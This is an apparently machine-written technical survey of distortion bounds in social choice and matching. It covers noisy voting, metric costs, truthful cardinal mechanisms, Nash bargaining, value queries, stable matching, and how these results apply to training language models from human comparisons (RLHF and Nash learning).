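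Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that some loss remains even with unlimited data. The probability curve is steepest near zero, so many small preferences have more influence than one large preference of the same total size. For β = 5, a difference of 1 moves a voter's probability by 0.493 from one half, and a difference of 0.01 moves it by 0.0125. About 39.5 voters with the small difference can therefore cancel one voter with the large one, although their total stake is only 0.395. An alternative with 2.53 times the welfare of the others can then tie with all of them, and the rule cannot tell which alternative it is. In general, if there are many alternatives and each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee distortion below

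$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about β/2 when β is large.

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly D. In units of β, let L = 1/4 be the slope of the probability curve at zero and ℓ its average slope from 0 to 1. Then the probability that a random voter prefers x to y, minus 1/2, is at most β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where U is average utility. If x is drawn from a maximal lottery and y is the optimum, this probability is at least 1/2 on average, so L·U(x) is on average at least ℓ·U(y). The loss is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals D.

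In February 2026, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* extended the analysis to complete rankings with the same kind of noise. It proved that Copeland and Borda have distortion at most 2D, improving on an earlier bound of D² for Borda. The table compares the results for large electorates with those for noiseless votes and unit-sum utilities.

| Rule | With noise | Without noise, unit-sum |
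|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | D, about β/2 | infinite |
| Copeland and Borda | at most 2D, about β | infinite |
| Plurality | at least about half the smaller of e^β and m | order m² |
| Random Dictatorship | close to m or more when β is large | order m^1.5 |
| Plurality Veto | at least (β ln m)/6 for a wide range of β | at least order n/m |

Noise thus reverses the ranking of the rules by distortion. Plurality does badly because many equally good alternatives can split the first-place votes. With 100 alternatives and β = 5, its distortion is at least about 49, while Copeland and Borda stay below 5.1. The evidence against Plurality Veto is weaker, since its lower bound exceeds Copeland's upper bound only with more than about 400 alternatives.

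The upper limit of 1 on utilities is milder than either normalisation, because it allows some voters to have much more at stake than others. The main assumption is that β is the same for everyone. This makes the noise a common unit, so a voter who chooses inconsistently is treated as having little at stake. The rule would therefore underestimate the stakes of a renter who votes carelessly and overestimate those of a homeowner who follows every detail of the proposal. Distortion is also unbounded again if utilities are arbitrary. If the highest stakes become ten times as large while the noise stays the same, rescaling utilities to the range from 0 to 1 multiplies β by ten, and the unavoidable loss grows almost in proportion.

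### Noise with metric costs

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, added noise to the metric model. In one version, a voter at distances d(a) and d(b) from two alternatives prefers a with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(d(a)/d(b))^{\theta}},$$

where a larger θ means less noise. For θ = 2 and a large electorate, Copeland has distortion at most 2, compared with 5 without noise. Random Dictatorship goes from 3 to at least order √m, and Plurality Veto from 3 to at least order m^(1/3).

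To see why, suppose all voters are at distance 1 from the best alternative and 10 from each of 100 others. A voter prefers any given distant alternative to the best one with a probability of only about 1%, so Copeland elects the best. But because there are 100 distant alternatives, each voter has a 50% chance of ranking one of them first. Random Dictatorship therefore elects an alternative at an average distance of 5.5 instead of 1.

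These results still need the metric assumption. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of two distances, so hidden weights cancel out and the common scale has to come from the shared space.

### Training language models on human comparisons

Gölz and colleagues developed their bounds to study how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single reward function to these choices as if one person had made them all. They then train the model to produce responses with high reward, while limiting how far it departs from the original model. Without this limit, RLHF selects the Borda winner, so its distortion is at least about β when β is large. The newer bound for Borda implies that this distortion is also at most 2D if people compare all pairs equally often.

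With the limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response c that the original model almost never gives. The reward function then mainly reflects how the other responses, a and b, perform against c. A tiny minority that loves b can give it a higher reward than a, which the majority likes slightly. Training cannot make c common, so it shifts the model towards b, although a has far higher average utility. If the choice of responses to compare is also correlated, no function of β bounds the distortion.

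Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. The method is a version of maximal lotteries that finds the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to produce the response people prefer. Its distortion is at most D for any limit and any choice of comparisons.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) accept these bounds in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and explain why more data of the same kind cannot remove the loss. Two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in total welfare unless the probability of a choice is a linear function of the difference in utility. A single comparison per person also cannot distinguish a population indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the distribution of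 preferences, but only under further assumptions about the form of those preferences.

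## How does the comparison of ordinal and cardinal mechanisms change when the assumptions are dropped?

We can compare ordinal mechanisms with two kinds of cardinal mechanism. The first is a planner who knows everyone's utilities and picks the best outcome. Distortion is the loss relative to this planner, and the table shows the lowest distortion that rankings can guarantee. The finite entries are orders of growth, except for voting with metric costs.

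| Assumption | Voting, deterministic | Voting, lottery | Matching, deterministic | Matching, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary costs | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Arbitrary utilities | infinite | m | infinite | n |
| Unit-sum utilities | m² | √m | n² | √n |
| Unit-range utilities | m | √m | n | √n |
| Metric costs | 3 | between 2.112 and 2.125 | between log n and n^0.79, up to logarithmic factors | between log n and n^0.79 |

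The second kind of cardinal mechanism has to ask people for their utilities, which they may misreport. The comparison is then only between rankings and the information a mechanism can get from people who answer in their own interest.

### Numbers that people may misreport

Range voting elects the alternative with the highest total of reported utilities, so it has distortion 1 if all voters report honestly. *Truthful approximations to range voting* gives an example of an election with unit-range utilities that shows why voters might misreport.

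| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

Range voting elects a, but voter 1 can make b win by reporting a utility of 0 for a. Any rule that prevents such lies must lose some welfare. Suppose a truthful rule always achieved 94% of the best possible welfare. With honest reports, it would have to elect a with probability at least 0.54, which would give voter 1 an expected utility of at most 0.838. If voter 1 reported 0 for a, the rule would have to favour b so strongly that voter 1's expected utility would be at least 0.88. Voter 1 would gain by lying, so the rule would not be truthful.

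A truthful mechanism can still make some use of numbers. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a cubic lottery for one agent and three items, in which the agent reports a value α for their second choice, on a scale where the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0. The agent gets the three items, from best to worst, with probabilities

$$\frac{6-2\alpha^3}{8},\qquad \frac{1+3\alpha^2}{8},\qquad \frac{1-3\alpha^2+2\alpha^3}{8}.$$

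Reporting a higher value α for the second choice lowers the agent's chance of getting its favourite, but also its chance of getting the worst item. If the second choice is really worth v, the agent's expected utility changes with α at the rate 3α(v − α)/4. This rate is positive when α is below v and negative when α is above v, so the agent does best by reporting honestly, with α = v.

With three agents, a mechanism can use this lottery for the first agent in a random order and let the second choose from what is left. This mechanism guarantees 69.9% of the best total under unit-range values, while no ordinal mechanism can guarantee more than two-thirds. In voting with three alternatives, mixing a similar lottery with the favourite of a random voter guarantees more than 66%, while truthful rules based on rankings cannot guarantee more than 64.1% when there are many voters.

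Much less is known about truthful voting with many alternatives. The lower bound of order m^(2/3) for truthful rules based on rankings also applies to rules that draw one voter and use that voter's numbers. For rules that combine several voters' numbers, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved only the 94% limit and a bound of order log m/log log m, which holds if voters may value two alternatives equally and alternatives vastly outnumber voters. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) does not settle the question, because its argument that m^(2/3) is optimal for all truthful rules relies on every such rule being ordinal, and the cubic lottery is truthful but not ordinal.

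### Why cardinal mechanisms do no better in matching

In matching, Random Serial Dictatorship has distortion of order √n under normalised values. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism, cardinal or ordinal, can improve on this order. A simplified version of their example has 10,000 agents and 101 desirable items, one of which is called x.

- 9,900 ordinary agents value x at 1 and each of the other desirable items at 0.01.
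- 100 special agents each value a different one of those 100 items at 1, and value x and the remaining 99 at 0.01.

Everyone values all other items at 0. The best matching gives the special agents their favourites and gives x to an ordinary agent, for a total of 101.

Now suppose that one of the special agents had ordinary values instead. The 9,901 ordinary agents could then get a total value of at most 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. We can assume that the mechanism treats identical agents alike, because shuffling the agents before it starts doesn't worsen its guarantee. Each ordinary agent therefore expects at most 2/9,901. By pretending to be special, the agent whose values changed could get the corresponding item with some probability p, which would be worth at least 0.01p to them. Truthfulness therefore requires p to be at most about 0.02.

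In the original example, the special agents therefore get only about 2 in total from their favourites. Item x adds at most 1, and the other desirable items add at most 0.01 each when they go to other agents. The mechanism's expected total is about 4, so it loses a factor of 25. Every agent's values add up to 2, so halving them gives a unit-sum example with the same loss.

### What the tie owes to normalisation

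Without normalisation, the best truthful cardinal mechanisms and the best ordinal mechanisms still have distortion of the same order, but that order is now n. Suppose n agents all want item x and value everything else at 0. An agent's expected utility is their value for x times their probability of getting it, so they would report whichever value gave them the highest probability. Under a truthful mechanism, an agent's probability therefore cannot depend on their own report. If everyone reports 1, some agent gets x with probability at most 1/n. That probability stays the same if this agent's value rises to a million, and the optimal welfare is then almost n times what the mechanism achieves.

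In voting, the same reasoning shows that truthful rules that use numerical utilities can't guarantee more than 1/m of the best welfare. Lee concludes that the problem "will become boring" without normalisation, since rules that use only rankings have the same limit.

The cubic lottery shows that agents can credibly report the shape of their preferences, but they cannot credibly report the scale. Normalisation fixes the scale by assumption, which lowers the loss from n to √n for both ordinal and cardinal mechanisms.

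It also determines the objective, and maximising the total can require agents to accept less than a random matching would give them. In the example with 10,000 agents, a random matching would give each ordinary agent an expected value of 0.0002. The matching with the highest total gives them only about half that on average, so they have a good reason to pretend to be special. A cardinal mechanism might do better than rankings if the objective did not require this.

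### The Nash bargaining benchmark

Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, use such an objective. Their benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the lottery over matchings that maximises the product of the agents' gains over a random matching:

$$\prod_i\,(u_i-o_i),\qquad o_i=\frac1n\sum_j v_i(j).$$

Here uᵢ is agent i's expected utility and oᵢ is what a random matching would give them. No agent may get less than oᵢ. Rescaling one agent's values doesn't change the solution, as with Nash welfare in voting, so the benchmark needs no normalisation. Unlike with Nash welfare, adding a constant to all of an agent's values doesn't change the solution either, because the constant cancels in uᵢ − oᵢ.

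In the example with 10,000 agents, the ordinary agents must now get a total utility of at least 1.98. Item x provides at most 1, so on average at least 98 of the other 100 desirable items must go to ordinary agents. The special agents therefore get their favourites with a probability of only about 2%, roughly the limit that truthfulness imposes.

Abebe and colleagues judge a mechanism by the agent it treats worst. A mechanism loses a factor of β if some agent's utility under the benchmark is β times their utility under the mechanism. They prove that every ordinal mechanism, truthful or not, loses a factor of at least n − 1. Their example with five agents has the following values, where ε is close to zero.

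| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − ε | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − ε |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four agents all rank item 1 first, have different second choices and are indifferent among the rest. The rankings do not show which of them has an almost worthless second choice. Any ordinal mechanism gives at least one of the four item 1 with probability at most 1/4. If that agent is the one whose second choice is almost worthless, its expected utility is at most about 1/4.

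As ε approaches zero, the benchmark gives item 1 to agent 1, item 2 to agent 5, and agents 2 to 4 their second choices. Everyone then has a utility of about 1, the highest possible, so no other lottery has a larger product of utilities. The unlucky agent gets 1/4 instead of the 1 they would get under the benchmark. With n agents, the same construction gives a loss of n − 1.

This loss is a small fraction of total welfare when n is large. If item 1 goes to agent 2 instead of agent 1, the total falls from about n to about n − 1, because a single agent bears the whole loss.

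### A truthful mechanism that uses the numbers

Abebe and colleagues' mechanism builds on an earlier one called partial allocation. That mechanism computes the lottery with the largest product of utilities, then multiplies agent i's probabilities by a fraction fᵢ. This fraction is the product of the other agents' utilities when agent i takes part, divided by the product they would have if agent i were absent. Agent i's final utility is therefore

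$$f_i\,u_i=\frac{\prod_{k} u_k}{\prod_{k\ne i}u'_k},$$

where u′ₖ is agent k's utility in agent i's absence. Agent i's report does not affect the denominator. The agent therefore wants the numerator to be as large as possible, which is also what the mechanism maximises, so an honest report is best. The fraction fᵢ is always at least 1/e, or about 37%.

Partial allocation sometimes leaves agents with nothing, which is unacceptable when everyone needs a house. Abebe and colleagues replace "nothing" with a random item:

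1. Draw half of the agents at random.
2. Run partial allocation for them, measuring utilities as gains over a random item.
3. Give each of these agents half of the resulting probabilities, and fill the rest with a random item.
4. Repeat the procedure with the remaining agents and whatever is left of the items.

Working with half of the agents at a time leaves enough of every item for step 3.

An agent has at least a 1/2 chance of being in the first half, where they get at least 1/(2e) of their utility in the Nash solution for that group. Removing the other agents removes competition, but it can still reduce an agent's utility in the Nash solution. Suppose agent a values items A and B at 1 and 2, agent b values B and C at 2 and 1, and agent c values only C. With all three present, b gets B and has utility 2. If c leaves, b can take C instead, so a and b share B and b's expected utility falls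 to 1.5.

If ρ is the largest factor by which such removals can reduce anyone's utility, the mechanism guarantees every agent at least 1/(4eρ) of their benchmark utility. Abebe and colleagues proved that ρ is at most of order 2^(2√log n), which grows more slowly than any power of n, and it never exceeded 1 in a large set of instances they tested. If ρ is 1, every agent gets at least about an eleventh of their benchmark utility, whereas an ordinal mechanism with 1,000 agents may give someone only 1/999.

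The mechanism achieves this without comparing how much each agent stands to gain. If every agent wants x and is indifferent among the other items, the benchmark gives each of them the same chance of getting x, even if one would gain a million times as much from it as the others.

### Asking honest people for a few numbers

If people answer honestly, a few questions can reveal both the scale and the shape of their utilities. Amanatidis and colleagues study voting rules that use all the rankings plus a limited number of value queries to each voter.

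With one query per voter, each voter reports the value of their favourite alternative, and the rule elects the alternative with the highest total from the voters who rank it first. In the housing example, these totals equal the true welfare of each option, so the rule accepts the proposal. In general, the best possible welfare is at most the sum of all the answers, which is at most m times the winner's total. One query per voter therefore lowers the distortion of deterministic rules from infinity to m, which is also the distortion of the uniform lottery.

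No deterministic rule with one query per voter can achieve distortion better than order m when utilities are arbitrary. If all voters have different favourites, the rule has to query each voter's value for their favourite, in case one of them is extremely valuable. This leaves no query to determine whether a second choice shared by many voters is worth nearly as much or almost nothing. With unit-sum utilities, the lower bound is only of order √m.

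Asking about each voter's top λ alternatives lowers the distortion to at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. A search is more efficient. Choose a number of thresholds k and let t = m^(1/(k+1)). The rule then works as follows:

1. Ask each voter for the value v\* of their favourite.
2. For each of the thresholds v\*/t, v\*/t², …, v\*/tᵏ, find the last alternative on the ballot that is worth at least that much. Asking about the middle of the remaining part of the ballot halves it each time, so this takes about log₂ m queries per threshold.
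3. Round each value down to the nearest threshold, and count anything below the last threshold as 0. The favourite keeps its value of v\*.
4. Elect the alternative with the highest total of rounded values.

For example, with 16 alternatives and one threshold, t is 4. If a voter values their favourite at 100, the rule finds the last alternative worth at least 25. It counts every alternative from the second choice down to that one as 25 and every alternative below it as 0.

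The proof considers two sources of loss. Rounding between thresholds reduces a value by at most a factor of t, so the values that the rule keeps for the best alternative add up to at most t times the winner's welfare. Each value that it counts as 0 is below v\*/tᵏ. The voters' values for their favourites add up to at most m times the winner's welfare, as with one query, so the discarded values add up to at most m/tᵏ times the winner's welfare. Since m/tᵏ equals t, the rule loses at most a factor of

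$$t+\frac{m}{t^k}=2\,m^{1/(k+1)}.$$

With k = log₂ m thresholds, t is below 2 and the distortion is below 4, however many alternatives there are. This takes on the order of log² m queries per voter. The utilities don't need to be normalised, because the first query reveals each voter's scale. The table gives the guarantees for 1,024 alternatives.

| Queries per voter | Distortion, asking about the top choices | Distortion, searching for thresholds |
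|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | – |
| 11 | 94 | 64 |
| 21 | 50 | 20 |
| 101 | 11 | 3.8 |

If each answer is within a constant factor of the voter's true utility, only the constants in the bounds get worse. Amanatidis and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing constant distortion takes more than order log m/log log m queries per voter when utilities are arbitrary.

Most of the questions can be comparisons, such as whether one alternative is worth at least twice as much as another. Once the rule knows the value of a voter's favourite, it can find all the thresholds this way. Comparisons reveal the relative sizes of a voter's utilities but not their scale, so a rule that uses only comparisons needs a normalisation. Under unit-sum, such a rule can use the relative sizes to estimate the favourite's share of the total, and it achieves constant distortion with order log² m comparisons per voter.

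*Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* gives a deterministic mechanism for one-sided matching that makes two value queries per agent and achieves distortion of order √n without assuming normalised utilities.

### Queries in stable matching

When both sides have preferences and the matching must be stable, one query per agent reduces the distortion from infinity to 2. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* measures distortion against the best stable matching, not the best matching overall. This matters because even the best stable matching may have zero welfare when an unstable one has positive welfare.

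The result relies on Deferred Acceptance, in which one side proposes to the other and each proposer gets the best partner they could have in any stable matching. Applicants with different stakes therefore don't compete with each other when applicants propose, and the same is true of employers when employers propose. The rankings omit only which side has more to gain.

The welfare of the best stable matching is at most the applicants' total utility when applicants propose plus the employers' total utility when employers propose. Choosing between the two versions of Deferred Acceptance by a coin flip therefore achieves at least half of the best stable welfare on average, for arbitrary utilities. No ordinal lottery over stable matchings can guarantee a larger fraction, even with unit-sum utilities. With one query per agent, an algorithm can guarantee half without a lottery. It asks each agent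 how much they value the partner they would get if their own side proposed, then lets the side with the larger total propose.

Improving on a factor of 2 takes many more queries. In the paper's example, there are n stable matchings, and the outcome matters to only one applicant and one employer. Each values all partners down to some point in their ranking at 1 and the rest at 0. One stable matching may give both a partner they value, for a total value of 2, while every other gives at most 1. To find it, the algorithm has to locate the points where the values drop to 0, which takes on the order of log n queries per agent, or on the order of n if it has to fix all its queries in advance.

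On the order of log(1 + nε)/ε queries per agent are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a distortion of 1 + ε. The algorithm searches only among each agent's possible stable partners. It spaces its thresholds evenly because the size of each rounding error matters only relative to the value of the agent's best stable partner.

### Reported intensities under metric costs

Cardinal information helps less when costs are metric, because rankings already guarantee a distortion of 3. Even knowing the exact ratios of each voter's distances lowers this guarantee only to 2. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, studied a simpler ballot on which voters rank the alternatives and mark a step in the ranking as strong if the nearer alternative is at most α times as far away as the next one.

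If marks are optional, the best distortion that deterministic rules can guarantee is still 3, because voters may leave out every mark. If voters must mark every strong step, an unmarked step shows that the two distances are fairly similar. But small differences add up over a long ballot. For α = 1/2, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2 with two alternatives, 2.88 with ten or 2.996 with twenty.

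The example for ten alternatives has two voters with opposite rankings and no marks. Whichever alternative wins, one voter ranks it in the lower half. That voter's distances may almost double at each of the first five steps down the ranking, from 0.065 to 2.06, while the other voter is at distance 1 from every alternative. The winner's total distance from the two voters is then 3.06, compared with 1.06 for that voter's favourite. No step is quite large enough to need a mark, but together the five steps make the last distance almost 32 times the first.

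The guarantee improves if strong steps come early. For α = 1/2, Abbaszadeh and colleagues obtain a distortion of at most 2.5 if every voter's first strong step comes directly after their second choice, 2.65 if after the third and 2.86 if after the fourth. They expect early strong steps to be common in real elections, because people often divide the options into a few they like and many they don't.

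Even when marks are optional, ignoring them can also greatly increase distortion for particular ballots. With ten alternatives and α = 1/2, any rule that ignores the marks has, for some ballots, at least 2.8 times the distortion of the best choice that uses them.
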